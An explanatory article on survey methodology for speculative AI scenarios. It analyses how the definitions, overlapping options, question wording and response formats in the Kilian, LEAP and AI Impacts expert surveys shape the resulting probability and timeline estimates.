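# Designing anonymous multiple-choice surveys about speculative AI scenarios

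## What these surveys ask and why they are used

Surveys about speculative AI scenarios ask people to judge AI developments that have not happened and may never happen, such as an arms race between governments or a machine that makes itself superhumanly capable within days. In an anonymous multiple-choice survey, respondents choose from fixed lists of answers, and no link is kept between an answer and the person who gave it. These surveys are a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of getting people to state their judgements, usually as numbers or categories.

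Analysts usually run these surveys because they lack data. For example, an analyst who wants to sort possible AI futures by likelihood and harm needs a value for "fast takeoff", the idea that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours or days. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past takeoffs to count. Asking people who know the field is better than making up a value, if only because outsiders can then read the question, see who answered and dispute the result.

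Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and its past. They also warn that these researchers are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces involved. Past performance is little help in identifying good forecasters, because few forecasts have resolved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this shortage among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked.

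### Forecasting an event and rating a condition

A forecasting question is about something that later events will settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes an example from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and others whom the institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count, because the models were already out and the question was about initial release. Without such a rule, nobody could score the answers later.

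Sometimes evidence about a forecast arrives quickly. In another wave that spring, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for AI when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. That was already most of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

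Answers to other questions can never be marked right or wrong. For example, a 2022 survey asked how likely it was that AI would advance in surprising jumps that society finds extremely difficult to manage or understand. There is no test for when society has failed to understand something, so two people could live through the same ten years and disagree about whether it had happened.

The answers can still help the analyst sort possible futures. The analyst first picks *dimensions*, or ways in which AI futures can differ, such as the speed of takeoff. Each dimension has a few possible states, called *conditions*, such as fast takeoff. Respondents rate the conditions one at a time. The analyst then combines one condition from each of several dimensions into a *scenario*, a description of a possible future. The ratings show which conditions respondents take seriously and which they would find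 alarming.

The difference between the two sorts of question matters more than it did a few years ago. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. A researcher who wants the odds of an election result therefore no longer needs to convene a panel of people. It is unclear how far this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" When the condition is vague, neither people nor AI forecasters have a track record to consult.

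### The Kilian survey

The 2022 survey comes from *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), all at the US National Intelligence University. They wanted inputs for a general morphological analysis, which lists the conditions of each dimension of a problem, removes inconsistent pairs and studies the remaining combinations. Normally a small group of researchers supplies the judgements. Kilian and colleagues thought this was fine for established problems with plenty of experts, but not for advanced AI, where knowledge is limited and disagreement broad, so they used a survey instead.

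Their framework has 14 dimensions in three classes.

| Class | Dimension | What its conditions distinguish | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological transition | Capability and generality | How powerful and how broadly able AI becomes | 4 |
| | Transition | How fast AI takes off | 4 |
| | Diffusion | How many hands hold advanced AI | 3 |
| | Timeframe | Years until machines can do most human cognitive tasks | 3 |
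| | Accelerants | What speeds progress up, such as a new insight or unused computing power | 3 |
| | Paradigm | Whether today's machine-learning methods suffice | 3 |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | Whether countries and companies cooperate, withdraw, monopolise or race | 4 |
| | Dominant risk class | Whether misuse, system failure or gradual social change is the main danger | 3 |
| | Technical safety risk | Which problem in making AI pursue the intended goals proves worst | 3 |
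| Control | AI safety | Whether current safety techniques work on stronger systems | 3 |
| | Actor | Who builds the first advanced AI | 4 |
| | International governance | How strong international rules and institutions are | 3 |
| | AI safety governance | How far AI companies coordinate on safety | 3 |
| | Region | Where the first advanced AI appears | 3 |

The last column adds up to 46. Kilian and colleagues refer to 47 conditions throughout, but their list of definitions and their table of results each contain 46.

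For every condition, the survey asked respondents for their "best assessment of the likelihood of the following condition occurring". It also told them to suppose that the condition did occur, and asked "what overall impact would you expect it to have on society and security". This impact question is conditional, and it leaves each respondent to decide what counts as impact and how to weigh it. LEAP panelists also answer conditional questions, but about things that statisticians measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In 2100, the forecast for the scenario that occurred can be checked against measured life expectancy, but there is no such measurement for overall impact on society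 and security.

The takeoff dimension, which the survey calls "Transition", gives an idea of what respondents had in front of them. The descriptions here are shortened.

| Condition | Description | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI develops in small steps, and an "AI winter", a long slump in the field, is possible | Decades or longer |
| Moderate uncontrolled | AI develops rapidly without a sharp break, but its jumps in capability surprise society, which can hardly manage them | Months or years, less than a decade |
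| Moderate competitive | AI develops rapidly without a sharp break; governments and companies expect radical change, pursue it for advantage and plan some control | Many months to years, less than a decade |
| Fast | A system of roughly human ability becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself | Minutes, hours or days |

Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each of the four conditions on scales that run to 100. Fast takeoff averaged 45 for likelihood and 88 for impact, the highest impact score of any condition in the survey. Slow takeoff averaged 33 for likelihood and 20 for impact.

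According to the form's opening page, headed *Scenario Mapping*, the exercise should take no more than ten minutes, every question is multiple choice from a drop-down menu, and answers will remain "completely anonymous". The page presents the project as research for a master's thesis and describes the exercise as "not exactly a survey". Respondents give two ratings for each of 46 conditions, or 92 in total, which leaves between six and seven seconds per rating, including the time to read the definition. The ratings are therefore first impressions, though possibly from people who had thought about the subject for years.

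Kilian and colleagues received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact. They suggest that the impact questions discouraged people because they called for speculation and value judgements, and feedback from respondents suggested the same. The model pairs the two scores for each condition as if they came from the same people, but at least 37 of those who judged likelihood did not judge impact.

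Kilian and colleagues write that their project "does not aim to predict any specific technological path" and that it sets out to show the breadth of plausible futures. Sarma and colleagues later gave similar advice about AI forecasts in general, recommending that planners use them to structure scenarios. They thank Kilian, among others, for comments, so the agreement is not entirely independent. Kilian and colleagues depart from their stated aim in the results, where they report the timeframe ratings as percentages and compare them with earlier forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The 79 quick ratings are better suited to showing a range of futures than to forecasting.

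### From a belief to a model input

The model receives a number based on what respondents believe, and seven design choices can each change that number: the definition, the question, the response scale, anonymity, recruitment, averaging and combination.

A researcher who expects AI to speed up its own development enormously over about six months would find that no takeoff condition in the table quite fits. Self-improvement appears only under "fast", which takes days, while six months falls under the moderate conditions. The researcher must then work out whether the question is about how likely the condition is or only whether it is believable. An answer of "about 60%" would fall on the border between "even chance" and "likely" on the scale. A researcher who works for an AI company may also answer more cautiously if the employer could find out, so respondents are promised anonymity.

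Researchers can answer only if the invitation reaches them, so recruitment affects who responds and whose answers are pooled. Averaging then turns up to 79 ratings into one number and drops the disagreement among them, which can be large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts makes up roughly half of the total variation in its forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own answers makes up the rest. Finally, the model averages the score for fast takeoff with the score for a condition from another dimension, such as the sufficiency of today's machine-learning methods. This produces a score for a *scenario pair*, two conditions taken together, even though no respondent rated that pair.

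### Larger surveys for comparison

Kilian and colleagues ran one survey with one set of wordings, so their data cannot show how a different wording or scale would have affected the answers. Larger surveys can help measure those effects.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the closest thing to an experiment. It is also called the AI Impacts survey, after the Berkeley research group that runs it with academic colleagues. Researchers who had published at leading AI venues received it in 2016, in the summer of 2022 (738 respondents) and in October 2023 (2,778 respondents). Grace and colleagues often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

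LEAP is smaller, but it surveys the same panel repeatedly. The panel consists of computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. By July 2026 the panel had completed its tenth wave.

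*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in subject to the Kilian survey. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of severity over the next five years. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability they gave to a catastrophic outcome was at least 10%, assuming that nobody takes extra precautions. The severity levels had explicit thresholds, such as more than a million deaths, whereas the Kilian impact question had none. Saeri and colleagues still caution that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

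Some of the best evidence on question design comes from timeline forecasts that are now out of date. In 2023, the combined forecast of the AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50% chance by 2116 of full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 69-year gap between such similar milestones is worth studying even if neither date is accurate.

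LEAP provides a more recent view, from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100, as judged by a majority vote of LEAP panelists. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, which matches the HLMI date from 2023, but the match means little because HLMI also covers physical work.

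## Defining the scenario conditions

A survey must define "fast takeoff" before respondents can rate it. A usable set of conditions meets four requirements. Each condition describes one thing, so that a rating has only one meaning. Only one condition in a dimension can come true, and the conditions cover everything that could happen in that dimension. Each description leads different readers to picture much the same state of the world.

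Conditions from different dimensions can occur together, such as a fast takeoff and an arms race, but takeoff cannot be both fast and slow.

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions are "not all mutually exclusive" and that this bothered some participants. They told respondents to rate each condition independently and left the connections for the model. That advice is reasonable for dimensions that influence one another, but it does not help a respondent who thinks that two conditions in the same dimension fit the future they expect, or that none does.

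The paradigm dimension nearly meets the requirements. Its three options are that today's machine-learning methods are enough for advanced AI, that they are enough with additions, or that advanced AI needs something entirely new. People could disagree about when an addition becomes a new approach, but every view fits one of the options. Most of the other dimensions have bigger problems.

### Overlaps and gaps

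The timeframe dimension mixes dates with durations. The last column counts each label's years from 2022, when the survey ran.

| Label | Wording of the definition | Label counted from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 years | "before 2040" | Before 2042 |
| 20 to 40 years | "between 2035 and 2070" | 2042 to 2062 |
| Greater than 40 years | "over 40 years" | After 2062 |

A respondent who expected high-level machine intelligence in 2037 could have chosen either of the first two bands. The year 2065 falls in the middle band by date but the last band by duration. Anyone who thought it would never arrive had to guess whether "over 40 years" included never.

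The three bands received average likelihoods of 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151. Probabilities for bands that don't overlap can't add up to more than 100. These bands do overlap, but that can hardly explain the whole excess, because respondents would have had to put about half their probability on the few years that fall in two bands. Either the ratings were not probabilities, or respondents rated each band too high when they considered it alone.

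The time bands overlap because of the dates in their longer definitions. Kilian's worksheet *AI Alternative Futures*, a spreadsheet in which respondents could enter their ratings, avoids this by listing the bands only as less than 20, 20 to 40 and over 40 years.

Other dimensions overlap too. In the region dimension, Japan fits both the US and Western European condition, which includes allies such as Japan, and the Asia-Pacific condition, which covers all of East Asia. Among the accelerants, a new algorithm that makes far better use of existing computers would count as a "compute overhang" and probably also as an "innovation".

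Some futures fit none of the conditions. For example, three evenly matched companies in one country are not "centralized" diffusion, which means one lab or government programme, or "multipolar" diffusion, which requires companies in several countries. They would count as multipolar under the shorter description in the likelihood form, headed *Instructions*, in which several large companies keep pace with one another.

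In the AI safety governance dimension, respondents can choose whether coordination between companies falls, rises or rises a lot, but not that it stays the same. The region dimension is inconsistent with the actor dimension. The actor dimension includes a condition for governments that build the first advanced AI, but the region definition for the US and Western Europe covers only "major companies", so an American government project has no region.

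### Several claims in one condition

The misuse condition begins with the words "Alignment is under control", meaning that developers have made AI pursue the goals they intended. It then describes more frequent and disruptive cyberattacks and disinformation, and more persistent surveillance. A respondent who expects criminals to do the most damage while alignment remains unsolved cannot express this view. The average likelihood of 62 therefore mixes views about misuse with views about alignment, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

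Read literally, the extra claim also prevents the analyst from building a consistent scenario that includes misuse and takes one condition from every dimension. The technical safety dimension has three conditions, each of which describes a different alignment problem as the most dangerous concern. None describes a world in which alignment is under control, so misuse contradicts all three.

Some definitions state a condition's consequences, which gives respondents part of the answer when they are asked to rate its impact. The arms race condition ends by stating that conflict is more likely, and the power-seeking condition includes a high potential to lose control. Respondents rated the impact of these conditions on society and security at averages of 86 and 84. A better arms race condition would describe what governments do and let respondents judge whether conflict becomes more likely.

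Bundling another claim into a scenario description can only make it less likely or leave its probability unchanged, since everything in it must come true. However, people often judge the more detailed description to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

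Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the analysts should have rated the combination no more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension and made the scenario easier to imagine. The analysts made this error even though they forecast for a living, so expertise in AI is unlikely to protect a respondent who has a few seconds for each rating.

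The ratings for the race dynamics dimension are consistent with this effect. In the paper's definitions, cooperation has 22 words, isolation 37, monopolisation 42 and the arms race 44. Their average likelihoods rise in the same order: 37, 49, 63 and 67. This may be a coincidence, and respondents had good reasons in 2022 to expect an arms race. The pattern also doesn't hold for the two moderate takeoff conditions, which have 36 and 53 words but the same average likelihood of 55. Only a comparison of short and long versions of the same condition could show whether detail raised the ratings.

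### One label, several pictures

Kilian circulated the conditions in more than one wording, and the takeoff durations changed along the way.

| Where the wording appears | Moderate takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the paper | Months or years, less than a decade | Minutes, hours or days |
| Worksheet | Months to years | Hours, days or months |
| Likelihood form | Years or a decade | Hours or days |

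The researcher in the earlier example expects AI to speed up its own development enormously over six months. That duration fits a moderate takeoff in the paper, either a moderate or a fast one in the worksheet, and neither in the form. The paper also mentions self-improvement only under fast takeoff, but the form includes "moderate self-improvement" in both moderate conditions. If one average included answers to different wordings, it combined ratings of different scenarios.

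A label can also bias how respondents imagine a condition. The moderate condition in which governments and companies expect rapid change is labeled "competitive" in the paper and "controlled" in the form. Respondents who read "controlled" may assume that the control works, but in the paper's definition people only plan efforts at control, and AI still makes unexpected jumps.

Careful drafting reduces this sort of confusion but doesn't eliminate it. Murphy and colleagues gave LEAP panelists background information, historical data and detailed rules for settling each question, but still had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

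### Why fast takeoff has only one version

The definition of fast takeoff doesn't specify whether people anticipated it. Kilian agreed with one person who looked at the survey that an anticipated fast takeoff would be extremely different from a surprise. Governments might have emergency plans for the first and nothing for the second. An earlier draft had about six takeoff options, including controlled and uncontrolled versions of fast takeoff, but that was too many to rank. Kilian was advised to cut the list to three but kept four, to preserve the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled for moderate takeoff.

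The distinction probably matters, since moderate takeoff had an average impact of 60 in the uncontrolled version and 50 in the competitive one. However, the competitive version also involves rivalry and possible conflict, so the two differ in more than anticipation. There is no way to tell how much of fast takeoff's score of 88 came from people who pictured a surprise.

Each new condition needs two ratings, so two more takeoff options would have raised the total from 92 to 96. That increase seems small for a clearer answer about fast takeoff, but the same argument could be made for other dimensions. Adding two conditions to each of the 14 dimensions would bring the total to 148 ratings. In a ten-minute exercise, respondents would then have about four seconds per rating and no time to read the definitions.

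### How the list of options affects the answers

A longer list has another cost, because the way a designer divides up the possibilities affects how likely each of them seems.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained one part of this in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability that A rather than B is true is

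*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Suppose A is a broad category made up of A₁ and A₂. Naming the two parts usually brings more to mind than the broad label does, so *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂) is at least as large as *s*(A), and often larger. In one experiment, students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

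Support theory applies to the Kilian survey because respondents rated each condition by itself. Someone who rates fast takeoff alone compares a vivid description with a vague "anything else", and so gives fast takeoff too much support and the alternatives too little. The same happens with the other three conditions, which pushes the total above 100. The average likelihoods of the four takeoff conditions add up to 188, though support theory may not explain the whole excess, since some respondents may have rated plausibility rather than probability.

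A different bias appears when respondents have to divide 100% among the options. Fox and Clemen (2005) called it partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggested that people start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

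A respondent might believe that AI progress has a 30% chance of being slow, 50% of being moderate and 20% of being rapid. Half of the 30% is for stagnation, meaning almost no progress. In this example, the respondent's answers fall halfway between these beliefs and an equal split across the options. Halfway is an assumption chosen to make the effect easy to see.

| Option | Belief | Answer with three options | Answer with four options |
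|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 15% | Counted under slow | 20% |
| Slow | 15% | 31.7% | 20% |
| Moderate | 50% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Rapid | 20% | 26.7% | 22.5% |

Each answer moves towards 33.3% with three options and towards 25% with four. The combined share for stagnation and slow progress therefore rises from 31.7% to 40%, even though the respondent's beliefs have not changed. Adding an option to make room for a neglected view also makes that view look more popular.

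### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

This problem arose in the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, in a question about AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists divided 100% among three scenarios based on how they expected a panel in 2030 to choose. Each scenario describes many abilities at once.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid advances, but no revolutions | Autonomous researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months |
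| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms or equals every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels fit for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
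| Household robots | Make coffee and handle a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

Under the instructions, panelists were to judge what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counted only if AI could do the job reliably and for no more than a human professional's pay. Since AI might progress quickly in one area and slowly in another, panelists were to pick the best overall match.

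Soon after the report came out, Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the slow scenario already describes something close to artificial general intelligence, with no lower scenario for people who expect AI to stagnate. Starting the list so high could also make large advances look like the normal course of events. Bouchard would have used stagnation or modest improvement as the lowest scenario.

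Household robots are Bouchard's best example. In a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism put general-purpose humanoid robots for household chores about a decade away. However, both forecasts are for more capable robots than the slow scenario requires. The scenario's robots work in only some homes and need a consistent environment and sometimes human help.

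The slow scenario looks much less ambitious on software. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. The slow scenario requires AI to handle only about half of eight-hour freelance jobs. A panelist could therefore find the scenario too ambitious about dishwashers but not ambitious enough about programming. Because the scenario bundles all these abilities, researchers cannot tell from the answer which of them the panelist had in mind.

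Murphy, who worked on the LEAP report, answered Bouchard in a personal capacity. Murphy said that respondents were choosing the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. The question was not meant to explore extremes, and more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse, Murphy argued. Murphy also pointed out that people disagree about where AI stands today. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, while Bouchard saw it as a great leap.

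The "best match" argument works as a rule for sorting answers, because someone who expects stagnation knows which option to choose. But it does not address the concern that the list itself influences people, and it makes the 28% that experts gave the slow scenario on average hard to interpret. In their summary, Murphy and colleagues first described that scenario as a plateau near current levels, with few improvements. Some panelists may have meant that, and others the considerable progress that Bouchard saw in the same text.

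Murphy also referred to other LEAP questions that cover a wider range, such as the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Its levels for AI run from 5, comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts gave levels 8 to 10 a combined 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which leaves 30% for the lower levels. The scale allows for sceptical forecasts, but it measures impact on society by 2040, so it cannot show how many panelists expected AI's abilities to stall by 2030.

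A fourth option, "less progress than in the slow scenario", could have shown that by separating the people in the 28% who expected roughly what the slow scenario describes from those who expected less. It would have added one line to a question that, as titotal noted, already ran to three and a half pages. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute and defended the question, agreed in the discussion under Bouchard's post that such an option might have been a good idea.

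The missing option would probably also have attracted some answers just by being listed, as in the stagnation example. It would have been safest to give half the panel three options and the other half four. If the combined share of the two lowest options had been close to 28%, the missing option would have mattered little to the overall result. A much larger share would have shown that the answers depended on the list, without proving that the longer list was the right one.

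Adding a "less than slow" option would not have resolved the disagreement about today's AI. Two panelists could both expect no progress before 2030, yet one would choose "slow", believing AI had already reached that level, and the other would choose "less than slow". The LEAP team had tested a section on current abilities but left it out to keep the survey short. Under Bouchard's post, one reader suggested the simpler solution of making the lowest scenario "no significant improvement" on 2025. Both panelists could then choose the same option without having to agree on what AI could do in 2025.

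## How wording changes the answer

Two questions that seem to ask the same thing can get answers decades apart. The gap is a framing effect if it comes from the wording rather than from what respondents believe. Researchers cannot detect a framing effect from one version of a question, because the answers may look sensible and agree with one another even if a different wording would have produced quite different numbers.

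Researchers use split-sample tests, in which each of two versions of a question goes to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. The two halves should hold much the same beliefs on average, so if the gap between their answers is too large to be chance, the wording caused it.

How large is too large depends on the number of respondents. Suppose that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is about the spread in the AI Impacts questions on human extinction. The standard error of the difference between two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ is then

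25 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

With 1,000 people in each group, this comes to 1.1 points, so a gap of two or three points would stand out. If the Kilian survey's 79 respondents were split into groups of 39 and 40, it would be 5.6 points, and the researchers could have detected only a gap of about 11 points or more. Researchers running a small survey can more easily use what large surveys have found about wording than run their own tests.

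Even carefully drafted questions need the tests. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the team asked trial respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant, then improved the questions accordingly. The answers still showed large framing effects.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest gap is between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when they could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

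In 2023, 1,714 usable answers were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 were about full automation of labor (FAOL). Each published date is the year in which the average of all the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

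The gap does not come from the averaging. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers from 2023. Some respondents had given the number of years until HLMI or FAOL reached a certain probability, and others had given its probability within a certain number of years. These are the median answers:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
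| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

(The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early survey, which the team kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

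The median chance within 20 years was 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so people answering the other questions may have allowed for wars or disasters that would delay automation. This can hardly be the main reason, because for it to explain the whole drop from 30% to 2%, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disruption within 20 years at roughly 93% or more.

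The questions that came before the FAOL question are a more likely explanation for the difference. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often a computing or mathematical job, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just said that one job will not be automatable for 80 years cannot consistently say that all jobs will be automatable in 20. The HLMI question included no such exercise.

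Respondents may also have read the definitions differently. Grace and colleagues write in their preprint that, in their experience of testing questions, people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have taken full automation to mean that employers actually replace their workers, contrary to the wording of the question.

Results from the 2016 survey suggest that people predict later dates when asked about specific jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, but the automation of AI research in 109. For those from North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. AI research is a single occupation, so the requirement that *every* job be automatable cannot explain these gaps. A concrete job probably brings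 more obstacles to mind than the phrase "every task" does. People may also see more in a job than its tasks, such as deciding which tasks are worth doing.

A third estimate from the 2023 survey is closer to the HLMI date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, for example, the whole distance would take 20 years at that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because half of all research areas could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

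In the split sample, one package of questions produced later dates than the other. The definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions all differed between the packages, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the gap. A third group could have answered the FAOL question without first answering the questions about specific jobs. If its dates had moved close to the HLMI dates, the job questions would have been the main cause.

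### Asking for a date or for a probability

The AI Impacts survey also varied the form of its timing questions. Half the respondents estimated, for example, how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople. The others estimated how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person kept the same form throughout to avoid confusion.

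The two forms of the question should agree. A respondent who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. In 2023, the median answer among respondents who gave a date was 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who gave a probability, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

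The averaged curves show the same difference, reaching 50% after 17 years for the 875 people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years for the 837 given fixed years. The form of the question therefore shifted the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still informative because both surveys used the same two forms in the same way. If one survey had used only fixed years and the other only fixed probabilities, nobody could have told whether the forecast changed because opinions had changed or because the question had.

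The effect also appears in questions about nearer, more ordinary events. For retail salespeople, the median respondent given fixed years put the chance at 50% by 2043. Adamczewski found that, among respondents asked to name the date for a 50% chance, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier. The 2016 survey had already shown an effect of question form in all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies.

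Two of the researchers behind the 2016 survey, working with new colleagues, found the effect again in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from 289 machine-learning researchers, using a less demanding definition under which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. It reports that the fixed-probabilities form produced timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years form. That figure seems to be a slip, because the regression predicted the logarithm of the timeline and the coefficient for the form was −0.57. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

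Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing these regressions to add that none of the significant results would survive a correction for testing many variables at once. This is less of a concern for the effect of question form than for the other variables, because the 2016 survey had already found that effect and the much larger 2023 survey found it again.

None of these surveys explains why the effect occurs. Each form of the question may provide part of the answer. Asking for the year in which HLMI reaches a 90% chance suggests that it will reach 90% at some point. Sceptics could type "never", which the analysts accepted, but sceptics had to think of that answer themselves. In the fixed-years form, a sceptic can enter a low probability for every date.

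No one knows which form produces more accurate forecasts. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in earlier research on forecasting, so they averaged the two, and the later AI Impacts surveys did the same. Zhang and colleagues left the question to future research. The survey also used both forms for narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, so researchers could compare the groups' scores as those milestones are reached.

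Even that comparison could mislead, because if AI advances faster than nearly everyone expected, the question form that produces earlier dates will score better whether or not it captures what respondents believed. A survey meant to record expert opinion needs the form that represents it faithfully, which may not be the one that predicts events more accurately.

The form of the question can matter less for comparisons between groups than for dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also used both forms when it asked people to predict other people's views. In the fixed-date form, AI researchers predicted an average answer of 44% from AI researchers and 53% from the public. In the fixed-probability form, their median predictions were about 2050 for AI researchers and 2040 for the public. They therefore expected the public to give AI with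 subjective experience a higher probability and an earlier date than researchers would. Members of the public predicted the opposite in both forms.

This is mildly encouraging for a survey meant mainly to rank conditions. The ranking is more reliable if every item has the same form, as in the Kilian survey, which kept the question the same and changed only the condition. The conditions still varied in length and detail, so wording could still have affected the ranking.

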